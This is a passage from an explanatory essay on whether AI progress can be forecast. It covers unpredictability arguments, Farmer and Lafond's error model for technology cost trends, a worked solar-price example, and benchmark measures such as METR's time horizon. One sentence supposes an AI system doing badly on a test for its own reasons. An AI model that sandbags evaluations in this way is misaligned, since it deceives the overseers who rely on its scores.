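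Using that last point to argue that fluent output is not intelligence would conflict with their own definition of AGI. The definition counts behaviour, since it includes any machine that copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that test scores exaggerate what AI systems can do because the test questions leak into the training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on this benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks and uses some private code. Leading models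 scored about 23% on it at its release, while comparable models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

Leaked answers inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes a model look worse than it is. The audit therefore doesn't show only that scores are too high. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the gap between the two benchmarks reflects harder tasks, and that flawed benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible.

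Landgrebe and Smith also expect machines to fail on sequences of text that are absent from their training material. A week after the date of their paper, 9 October 2026, one of Anthropic's models found the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by the company's account. No training data can have contained that result, because nobody had found it yet. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, like Go, which their book treats as a closed setting where machines can excel. That reply would be consistent, but it would not defend their claims about conversation, which they regard as an open setting.

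### Predicting a more intelligent agent

Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else". *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI theory website Arbital, quotes Vinge's account. Vinge (1993) generalized the point in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that the creation of superhuman intelligence would be a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

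Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If someone could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. The argument resembles Popper's proof that nobody can announce a discovery before making it, except that the predictor is limited by ability rather than time.

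The proof covers less than the paper's title suggests. Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of such a system, even if its goals are known. He says statistical predictions can still do better than chance. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes can be predicted on a coarser scale even though their details can be worked out only by simulating every step.

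Even single actions are sometimes predictable. An amateur can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, because the best move is obvious, but can't predict every move of the game. Arbital notes that in a very simple, closed game people may already know the best play, so a smarter player can't surprise them.

*Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008) gives a related proof that any sufficiently intelligent entity must appear contradictory to an observer with limited abilities. The proof assumes that the entity has a finite lifetime and a deterministic environment. The paper takes this to mean that more intelligent beings are harder to predict with deterministic rules, which does not rule out predicting them with probabilistic ones.

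Yudkowsky's reply is that one can expect Kasparov to win without knowing his moves. In *Belief in Intelligence* he compares Kasparov with an ordinary grandmaster and says he is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. He would guess the same move for both in any given position, so his belief that Kasparov is better consists entirely of giving him a higher probability of winning. A commenter on the post finds nothing mysterious in this and compares it to a thermostat set to 20°C. People can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

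The Elo rating system, which chess organisations use to rank players, makes such predictions exact. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player's expected score in one game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. For a 400-point advantage, 10 to the power −1 is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Predicting the moves is far harder. Even an observer with a 50% chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves has only about one chance in a trillion of getting all 40 right in a 40-move game. Over 100 games, however, the stronger player should score about 91 points, with a standard deviation of about 3 if there are no draws and the games are independent. The formula contains no information about chess strategy. It uses only the two ratings, which come from past results.

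The Elo formula converts two players' known ratings into an expected result, but those ratings do not show how fast either player will improve. Forecasting AI progress is harder in this respect, because the forecaster has to predict the ratings themselves, years ahead and for systems that nobody has built yet.

### What this implies for the record of AI capability

A trend forecaster works from dated measurements, such as test scores, and does not try to model a mind, so Landgrebe and Smith's main argument bears on the forecast only indirectly. If they are right, progress must stop somewhere short of human general intelligence. That is itself a confident prediction about the long-run trend, but it includes no date or score at which progress will stop, so it is compatible with almost any rate of progress over the next few years.

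A sceptic could make better use of Landgrebe and Smith's theory by applying it to the people who build AI. Researchers are complex systems under the theory's definition, and so are the companies and markets they depend on. If no predictive model fits data from a complex system, then none fits the record of AI progress. The same reasoning would also rule out life insurance tables and forecasts of electricity demand, which are accurate enough for businesses to rely on.

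Landgrebe and Smith do not seem to go that far. Their book makes an exception for models of certain features of infectious diseases, and in *Why machines do not understand* (2023) they say that a machine can partially emulate the mind in the way a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. Weather forecasts are incomplete and lose most of their value beyond a week or two, but within that range they give useful probabilities, and a trend forecaster would be content with something similar.

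Their point about ergodicity does raise a real difficulty, because AI has only one history. Nobody can rerun the past seventy years to see how often progress would have been as fast. A forecaster has to estimate the odds from successive years of that history, which works only if the years are reasonably alike. One long run of the coin-tossing game is enough to estimate its odds because they are the same in every round. If the nature of AI research changed every few years, its history would be much less informative.

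The record has less bearing on Yampolskiy's proof, because the proof concerns the individual acts of a system smarter than any person, and most of the record comes from systems that were not. Vinge trusted the trend up to the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but not beyond it. In the essay where he announced the end of extrapolation, he noted that computer hardware had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" and, largely on that basis, said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

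The proof becomes more relevant as AI systems take over the research that produces their successors, because agents smarter than the forecaster may then make the discoveries. According to Yudkowsky, this makes the individual steps harder to foresee, but if the forecaster knows what the agents are trying to achieve, it doesn't necessarily make the result harder to foresee. If a system had its own reasons to do badly on a test, its score would depend on its aims as well as its ability, and a trend in past scores might not continue.

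Either argument would rule out trend forecasting only if the irregularity of individual minds and actions carried over into the overall measure instead of largely averaging out. The irregularity would also need to have no stable odds, because large but stable irregularity only widens the forecast range. Suitable evidence would be a record in which the growth rate of AI capability changed often and by large amounts, with earlier changes giving no guide to later ones. Forecasts that missed their stated ranges much more often than they should have would also count. Finding out whether the record looks like this requires data, not definitions of complexity and superintelligence.

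## The case that technological trends can be forecast with known error

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his forecasts of computing, argues that technological trends can be predictable even though individual projects are not. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) said he could give a figure for the cost of a unit of computing in 2010, or of reading one letter of DNA in 2012, and that it would probably be correct. He compared technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but physicists can very precisely predict the overall properties of trillions of trillions of molecules colliding chaotically.

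In a container of 10²³ independent molecules, chance fluctuations in the average energy are on the order of one part in 300 billion. This lets physicists predict the pressure of the gas, but only for a given temperature and volume. If someone lights a burner under the container, every molecule speeds up, and averaging over the molecules could not have predicted that. Wars, interest rates and chip shortages can affect technology in the same way.

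The gas analogy may explain why the sum of many projects is smooth, but not why it rises, let alone at a steady rate, because a gas left alone has no trend. Kurzweil has a separate theory for that, in which technology continues an acceleration that began with biological evolution. A forecaster can use the analogy without accepting the theory, but still needs data on how fast a technology improves and how much the rate varies.

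### When averaging works

Suppose that a year's progress is the average of the contributions of n projects. Each contribution has variance σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the projects are unrelated and 1 if they always do well or badly together. The variance of their sum contains n terms of σ², one for each project, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of projects. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

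σ²[1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)]

As the number of projects grows, the variance approaches ρσ². This remaining variance comes from shocks that hit all the projects at once, so adding more projects never removes it. The table gives the standard deviation of the average as a share of one project's standard deviation.

| Number of projects | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
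| 10 | 32% | 44% | 74% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 32% | 71% |

With a correlation of 0.1 between them, ten thousand projects are together no steadier than ten independent ones. Kurzweil's gas belongs in the ρ = 0 column, but technology projects almost certainly don't, because AI companies buy similar chips, read the same papers and depend on many of the same investors. The formula also assumes that every project counts equally, but AI companies are few and unequal in size, and a single discovery at one can outweigh a year's work at the others.

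A common shock hit the solar industry in 2026. According to PV Tech's *Scrapping of China's PV export tax rebate prompts panic buying*, China decided to abolish its tax rebate on exported solar products from 1 April, having already cut it from 13% to 9% in November 2024. This raised costs for all exporting manufacturers at once, so their average cost rose too.

Common shocks keep the noise in any one year from averaging out completely across projects, but they do not make forecasting impossible. A shock that hits every project this year can still offset a different shock next year, as in the nine-year example. Farmer and Lafond measured how large the yearly shocks are and how they relate to one another, which determine whether they cancel enough for forecasts to be useful.

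### Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of a technology's unit cost as a random walk with drift. They assume that all technologies follow the same kind of process, each with its own drift and noise. They started with 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, covering chemicals, energy, computer hardware, genomics, household goods and food. They dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, petrol, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. The remaining 53 improved at very different rates.

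| Technology | Average change in log cost per year | Noise | Approximate change in cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | −57% |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | −39% |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | −10% |
| Polystyrene | −0.06 | 0.09 | −6% |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | −2% |
| Nuclear electricity (dropped) | +0.13 | 0.22 | +14% |

They tested the model with hindcasts, which forecast a past date from data available before it. For each technology and every possible starting year, they used only the five most recent yearly changes in cost to forecast every later year for which they had data. They estimated the drift as the average of those five changes. The intermediate costs cancel out of the sum, so this amounts to drawing a line from the cost five years earlier to the cost in the starting year and extending it. The tests produced 6,391 forecasts up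 to 20 years ahead.

Five changes is a very short record. Farmer and Lafond chose it because many of their series have only 15 or 20 points, and a longer record would have left fewer years to test against. They were more interested in predicting the size of their errors than in making the errors small.

### Where the errors come from

Let τ be the number of years ahead, m the number of past changes used to estimate the drift, and K the standard deviation of the yearly noise. A forecast can miss because new shocks arrive after it is made, or because the forecaster has the wrong drift. If the yearly shocks are independent, the variances of the new shocks add up to K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m noisy changes, so its own variance is K²/m, and since the forecaster applies the mistake in every one of the τ years, its effect on the forecast has a variance of K²τ²/m. The mean squared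 error is the sum:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

Misjudging the drift and later shocks contribute equally to the mean squared error when the forecast covers as many years as the record. For longer forecasts, most of the error comes from misjudging the drift. A 20-year forecast based on five years of changes has a mean squared error of 100K², of which 80K² comes from the drift and 20K² from later shocks.

In the nine-year example (drift 1, noise 0.5, a ratio close to the one for transistors in the table), the standard deviation was 1.5 units because the forecaster knew the drift exactly. If the forecaster has to estimate the drift from five past changes, the standard deviation rises to 0.5 × √(9 + 81/5), or about 2.5 units. With 20 past changes, it is 1.8 units.

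With only five changes, the forecaster also has a poor estimate of how large the noise is. Five quiet years can make a volatile technology look calm. Farmer and Lafond correct for this with a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of changes. When m is 5, the factor doubles the mean squared error, measured against the estimated noise. Because the noise is estimated, the errors should also follow Student's t-distribution, which resembles a bell curve but gives large misses more often.

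When Farmer and Lafond compared these predictions with the hindcasts, the errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula implies, but the mean squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. They attribute the excess to shocks in successive years tending to push the same way. They therefore changed the model so that part of each shock carries over into the following year:

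yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here vₜ is the new shock in year t, and θ is the share of last year's shock that recurs this year. They found that a θ of 0.63 matched the errors across horizons from 1 to 20 years. This is not itself a correlation. It implies a correlation of about 0.45 between the changes in neighbouring years, which sounds plausible for costs that depend on investment booms, gluts of supply and the prices of raw materials. The mean squared error becomes:

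K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

When the forecast horizon and the past record are both long, a θ of 0.63 multiplies the original formula by about 1.9. In the nine-year example with five past changes, it raises the standard deviation from 2.5 units to 3.3. That is a third of the expected gain, about twice the 17% from the simplest calculation.

Farmer and Lafond then divided each error by the size the formula predicted. This put errors in a two-year forecast of transistor prices on the same scale as errors in a fifteen-year forecast of polystyrene prices, so they pooled all the errors into one distribution, which closely matched the t-distribution. To test whether the small differences could be due to chance, they simulated 10,000 data sets in which the model was true. About a fifth of these showed differences at least as large as the real ones.

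This bears on Deutsch's view that nobody can assign probabilities where new knowledge matters. Farmer and Lafond used no information about how any of the technologies worked or what engineers would discover next, but across thousands of forecasts, large and small errors occurred about as often as their formula implied. They admit they can't explain why technologies improve at such different rates, and they hope someone eventually will. Deutsch would ask for roughly that explanation, but they got useful probabilities without it.

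The match would be more impressive if Farmer and Lafond had fixed θ beforehand, but they chose 0.63 because it made the predicted errors as large as the observed ones. When they estimated θ directly from the cost series, the average was about 0.25, and the model with that value failed their test. The higher value may therefore be making up for something the model lacks, such as drifts that change over time. They say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified, and would be surprised if θ were the same for every technology. Still, they tuned only one number, and it had to fit 20 horizons at once.

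Farmer and Lafond also found better evidence against the view that progress has no stable odds. Their forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, by about as much as they should if the process were stationary. If drifts changed often, the older data would have misled the forecasts, and using only the last few years would have worked better. Some of their series contain structural breaks, which they did not model separately, so the measured errors already include the damage those breaks did to forecasts. They also found little sign that extreme yearly shocks were much more common than a bell curve implies, although their short series contain few chances to see one.

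But much of the data comes from a calm period. Many of the series are for chemicals, and most of those come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The next year the price of oil began to quadruple, which raised the cost of making plastics and many other chemicals all at once. A data set that ends just before a large common shock tends to make technology look steadier than it is.

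### The forecast for solar modules

Farmer and Lafond used the model to forecast the price of solar modules (the panels without installation). A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. The price of coal, by contrast, had no clear trend over 150 years. From 33 yearly changes in the solar price since 1980, Farmer and Lafond estimated that its logarithm had a drift of −0.10 and noise of 0.15.

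Over the 17 years from 2013 to 2030, the expected change in the log price is 17 × −0.10, or −1.7. Since e to the power −1.7 is about 0.18, the middle forecast is 18% of $0.82, or 15 cents. The spread depends on τ + τ²/m, which is 17 + 289/33, or about 25.8. With this value and θ = 0.63, the formula gives a variance of 47.4 times the yearly variance of 0.0225, or 1.07, so the standard deviation is about 1.03. For the price to be at least as high as in 2013, the log price would have to be at least 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations, above its expected value. Under a normal distribution, the probability of this is about 5%.

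Most of that 5% comes from allowing for estimation error and for shocks that carry over. If Farmer and Lafond had used the simplest version of the model, which assumes that the drift is known exactly and that shocks are independent, the standard deviation would have been 0.62 and the probability only 0.3%. Allowing for error in the estimated drift raises the probability to 1.3%, and also allowing for shocks that carry over raises it to 5%.

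Prices since then have fallen much faster than the middle forecast. The International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics, an annual industry report, used published market prices to calculate an average spot price of 9 cents a watt at the end of 2025 (ITRPV, 2026). That is about 6.5 cents in 2013 money, since US consumer prices rose by nearly 40% over those twelve years. The same forecasting calculation for 2025 gives a middle forecast of 25 cents and a 95% range from about 5 cents to $1.23. The actual price is near the bottom of that range. Under the model, the probability of a price that low or lower was about 5%.

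A forecast that gave only the middle number would have been wrong by a factor of almost four. The actual price fell within the forecast range, but the top of that range is 25 times the bottom, so only an extreme price would have fallen outside it. One outcome can't show whether the probabilities were good. The comparison is also a little unfair, because it uses a spot price at the end of a year, while Farmer and Lafond used yearly average selling prices.

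The choice of market makes an even larger difference. S&P Global (2026) reported that modules delivered in the United States in the first quarter of 2026 cost an average of 34.4 cents a watt, including duties. That is about 25 cents in 2013 money, close to the middle of the forecast. But S&P Global also put US prices at about three times those in China and Europe. The international price is the better comparison, because Farmer and Lafond were forecasting the price of the technology without the effect of tariffs. Still, the forecast could look excellent or poor depending on which price is used.

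Part of the recent fall in module prices may not reflect technological progress. ITRPV attributes the 2024 collapse partly to overcapacity. At the end of 2025, manufacturers could have made about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year, but they shipped 706. When factories compete for too few orders, prices can fall because manufacturers give up their profits, and prices may rise again when weaker firms close. Such shocks should fade, unlike the lasting shocks in a pure random walk.

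The shock of early 2026 has been more durable so far. In January, pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026) reported that a benchmark for Chinese export prices had reached $0.115 a watt, after jumping nearly 13% in a week. At the end of July the same benchmark was $0.109, according to *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). About three-quarters of the rise since mid-December had lasted half a year, which fits a random walk better than a fixed trend.

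The price would now have to rise about twelvefold, after inflation, to return to its 2013 level by 2030. If Farmer and Lafond repeated their calculation from the end of 2025, with the same drift and noise, the probability of such a rise would be negligible. Distributional forecasts are meant to change like this over time.

### Forecasting from time or from production

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building aeroplanes fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. Engineers call this relationship an experience curve, and often explain it by saying that firms get better at making a product as they make more of it. If that is right, a forecast of solar panel costs based on cumulative production should be more accurate than one based on the date, because production is closer to the cause of falling costs than the passage of time is.

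Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested this on 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. In their model, the change in log cost is a constant ω times the change in log cumulative production, plus noise. They estimated an ω of −0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling of cumulative production lowers the price by 23% (2^−0.38 ≈ 0.77).

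When the hindcasts were repeated, the experience curve was given a large advantage: the forecaster was assumed to know how much firms would produce in the future. Even so, the experience curve predicted only slightly better than a forecast based on the date alone. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The reason is partly arithmetic. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, then a model in which log cost changes by ω for each unit of log production gives a change of ωr every year. That is indistinguishable from a constant drift. For solar modules, −0.38 times the past growth rate of 0.318 gives −0.121, and the drift that Lafond and colleagues measured directly was also −0.121. (It is larger than the −0.10 in the earlier study because they used a longer series.)

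Cumulative production grows at a nearly constant rate even when yearly production does not, because one poor year hardly changes a total built up over decades. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximation for this smoothing. If yearly production grows at an average rate g with volatility s, the growth of cumulative production has a volatility of about s√tanh(g/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. With growth and volatility both at 10%, this is about 2%. When cumulative production grows this steadily, it is hard to tell whether a technology improves with experience or simply with time. The data would clearly favour experience curves only if production growth had been much more volatile than it was.

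The experience curve and the time trend give different forecasts when production growth slows. In their solar example, Lafond and colleagues assumed that log cumulative production would keep rising by 0.32 a year. By ITRPV's figures, it rose by about 0.25 in 2025, because shipments grew only from 703 to 706 gigawatts. If shipments stayed flat for another year, it would rise by only 0.20, and the experience curve would give a price fall of about 7%, compared with 11% from the time trend.

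The experience curve has been fairly steady. ITRPV's latest fit to prices from 1976 to 2025 gives a fall of 26% per doubling, compared with 24.9% two editions earlier, even though prices collapsed in between. A fit to such a long record changes slowly, even if the underlying trend has shifted. ITRPV also points to large departures from the line between 2003 and 2012, so a planner who trusted it in the middle of that period could have been badly wrong for years.

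Production has proved less reliable to extrapolate than cost. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth trend of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. Solar power remains far short of that. They had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to drift away from exponential growth, and they had no tested formula for the error in their production forecast. They compared it with an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels would generate 16% of electricity by 2050. That scenario also lacked a measured margin of error, and it now looks much too cautious.

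Lafond and colleagues also caution that nobody has established that production causes the fall in cost. Lower prices attract more buyers, so falling costs may partly cause the growth in production, and research spending or larger factories may drive both. This matters to a government that wants cheaper panels, because subsidising production will help only if production is a cause. A forecaster who expects the industry to carry on as before can predict next decade's price without settling the question.

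AI forecasters can similarly project performance from its trend over time or from growth in computing power. As long as computing power grows at a steady exponential rate, past data provide little evidence about which approach is right. The choice becomes important when that growth speeds up or slows down, which is also when forecasts are most needed.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Farmer and Lafond's method partly solves the problem that AI has only one history. Solar power also has only one, so they judged the reliability of their solar forecast from the errors in their forecasts for other technologies. If AI is similar to those technologies, a forecaster can use the same errors to judge the reliability of an AI forecast. There are several reasons to expect the resulting error bars to be too narrow or off-centre.

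Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies with hindsight, using each one's whole record to decide whether it had improved. A forecaster partway through that record would not have known the result. If the forecaster had extended a promising early trend in a technology that later stalled, the error may never have entered their statistics. Farmer and Lafond mention, for example, that the cost of building coal-fired power plants fell for decades and stopped falling around 1980. AI has plainly been improving and would pass their test today. But the error formula applies to technologies that kept improving long enough to pass on their full record, and nobody can yet say that AI will be one of them.

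The same selection may have hidden some of the bias in long-range forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in either direction up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly less than forecast, though there were far fewer forecasts to judge from. Including technologies that stalled would probably make the long-range forecasts look even more optimistic. Solar module costs, however, fell more than forecast, so the average bias is a poor guide to any one technology.

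The speed of improvement matters more for AI. Across the 53 technologies, the ones that improved fastest were also the noisiest. A straight line fit the relationship well, with noise equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond had no reason to expect this, but they suggest that firms may accept more risk to progress faster, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

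Suppose that some measure of AI capability has doubled every year for five years, and that it behaves like a typical technology in their data. Doubling every year is a growth rate of 0.69 in natural logarithms, which implies noise of about 0.55. The expected gain over the next five years is 32-fold. Because the forecast is based on only five past changes and shocks carry over from one year to the next, its standard deviation is about 2.2 in logarithms, or slightly more than three doublings. The gain would then have roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between 3.5-fold and 290-fold. The measure could reach the expected level about three years early or late.

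That range is wide but still informative, because even its lower end is a substantial gain. An actual AI measure may be steadier than this, in which case a forecaster should use the smaller noise, though five years can look calm by luck. A longer record would help a great deal if the drift had stayed the same throughout, but AI's drift may have changed. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of 50 years or less. If AI systems do more of the research that improves them, the useful span could be much shorter.

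Pooling forecast errors is also harder within AI. Farmer and Lafond could compare polystyrene with hard disks, whose costs were largely unrelated. AI has hundreds of benchmarks, but models from the same few companies set the records on most of them, so a forecast that fails on one will often fail on the rest. By the averaging formula, a hundred benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent ones. An AI forecaster who reports thousands of successful hindcasts across benchmarks may have tested the method on very few separate events.

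The unit of measurement is the hardest part to carry over to machine intelligence. After adjusting for inflation, a dollar per watt means nearly the same thing in 1980 as in 2013, but Farmer and Lafond complain that such steady units are hard to find. Television sets improved so much that the price of "a television" hardly describes one product, and cleaner power stations cost more to build for reasons unrelated to slow progress. The long solar series, Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), also joins three sources, one for 1975–2003, one for 2004–2009 and a European price index from 2010.

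AI capability has no standard unit comparable to the watt. A test score stops at 100%, so it cannot follow a random walk with drift for long, and a gain from 50% to 60% may take more or less progress than a gain from 80% to 90%. The nearest equivalent to Farmer and Lafond's data would be the price of a fixed capability, such as the cost of reaching a set score on a set test with an AI system. That price could keep halving, and their method would suit it well. But it would describe only the cost of what AI systems can already do, while most people who ask about AI progress want to know what the systems will be able to do next.

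## Whether uneven abilities add up to a measurable trend

AI capability has no standard unit like the watt, so anyone tracking it has to construct a measure from test results. The two most discussed measures are the time horizon and Epoch AI's combined ability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both have risen fairly smoothly, even though scores on single tasks often move erratically. A general ability may be growing underneath the noise, but the smoothness might also come from how researchers choose and score the tasks.

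### Single tasks

The 2022 LessWrong post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* tested whether AI keeps improving quickly on tasks where it has already improved quickly. The post used published scores for language models of different sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For each task, it compared the gain from a small model to one with 7 billion parameters with the gain from there to Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion. The correlation between the two gains was about zero, whereas it should have been positive if some tasks were inherently easy for AI. The result was the same for a second set of tasks and for the step from Gopher to its successor, Chinchilla. For Google's PaLM models, the earlier gain explained only 4% of the variation in the later one.

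The author replied that noise in the scores was unlikely to explain the result, because noise alone would produce a negative correlation. Suppose the middle-sized model gets lucky on a task and scores 5 points too high. Its gain over the small model then looks 5 points too large, and the large model's gain over it looks 5 points too small. If tasks differed only by luck, the correlation between the two gains would be −0.5. The author did find a negative correlation among the smallest Gopher models, which were probably close to guessing. For the larger models, noise would have had to cancel out lasting differences between tasks every time, which the author thought unlikely.

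The cancellation need not be exact, however. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in one score, and let v be the variance of the lasting differences between tasks in how much they gain at each step. The correlation between successive gains is then:

(v − σ²)/(v + 2σ²)

This is zero when v equals σ². With about sixty tasks, chance alone typically shifts a measured correlation by about 0.13 in either direction, so any v from roughly half of σ² to twice σ² would give a correlation that is hard to tell from zero. The noise is also large. On a task with 100 questions, as many of these had, the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 5 points, so lasting differences of about 5 points between tasks could have gone unnoticed. One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the author's, arguing that if noise alone gives a negative correlation, a correlation of zero is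 evidence of some lasting signal. Another objected that sixty tasks scored on the same few models are closer to one observation than to sixty, because a quirk in any of those models affects all the tasks.

Even if the result holds, it does little to undermine trend forecasting. The author compared task scores to a stock index that rises over time through unpredictable movements, which is a random walk with drift. A forecaster can still estimate the average gain across sixty tasks without knowing which will gain most next, as long as the forecast errors for different tasks are not strongly correlated.

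### Sudden abilities and scaling laws

Some abilities seemed to be missing until models reached a certain size. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) summarize the dispute over this pattern in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. Two 2022 papers, one by Ganguli and colleagues and one by Wei and colleagues, argued that abilities can appear abruptly as models grow and are hard to predict from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of the abruptness may come from how researchers score the tasks.

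If a model computing a ten-digit sum gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Researchers who score single digits would see steady improvement, while those who score whole answers would see almost none at first and then a sharp rise.

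The leap still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer, since a single wrong digit makes a bill wrong. But a forecaster who also records partial credit has some warning of it, so in cases like this, whether progress looks predictable depends on the choice of score.

Researchers have had more success with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Loss can fall along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as developers add computing power and data. Scores on particular tasks follow scale less reliably. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off, and some get worse. Its method trains a neural network to extend each task's record of past scores, without assuming that all tasks follow one type of curve. The average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56%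 for S-shaped scaling curves. That is a good result for supposedly erratic tasks, although extending the record of a model already in training is easier than forecasting the scores of one that nobody has built.

How models were trained also matters. In its review of earlier research, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that task accuracy often follows a simple power law in computing power when researchers control the training closely. The relationship is much noisier across models from many developers. Later training can bring out hidden abilities, so models trained with similar computing power may perform very differently.

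Loss has the same problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A Japanese news summary of his article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an ability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 scored 137 against o3's 149, even though its lower loss should make it the better model. A smooth trend in loss can therefore miss much of the progress that people want to forecast, which is a good reason to build measures from task results.

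### How the time horizon works

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research nonprofit, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the influence of very slow attempts. The current set has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), about four people typically attempted each task, but METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

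METR next runs an AI system on the tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task, and t is how long the task takes a person. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right side, α represents the system's ability, and β is the rate at which success declines as tasks get longer. The probability is 50% when the right side is zero, which happens when log₂ t equals α/β. That value of t is the system's 50% time horizon. It describes how hard a task the system can manage, not how long the system works, which is usually much less time than a person needs.

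On METR's original tasks, β averaged about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by about 45%. Other curves fit the data too. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposes that a system has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success. The table compares the two curves for a system with a one-hour horizon.

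| Length of task | METR's curve (β = 0.6) | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 8% | under 0.01% |

Ord found that his curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, better for some systems and worse for others, though he compared them by eye and called for a formal test. The curves' predictions differ slightly for short tasks and enormously for long ones, so a system's 50% horizon is not enough to predict how often it will succeed on a task sixteen times as long.

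A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of what makes a task hard for an AI system is evidently unrelated to its length.

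In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (2025), Ududec, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, found further signs of this in the errors of METR's fit. If only ability and task length mattered, those errors should look random, but they were correlated within groups of AI systems and within groups of tasks. Ududec then modelled each task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. This removed the pattern among systems but not among tasks.

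AI systems have also been becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. The post *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025) pointed out that the leading systems of that year had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Six months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

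### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

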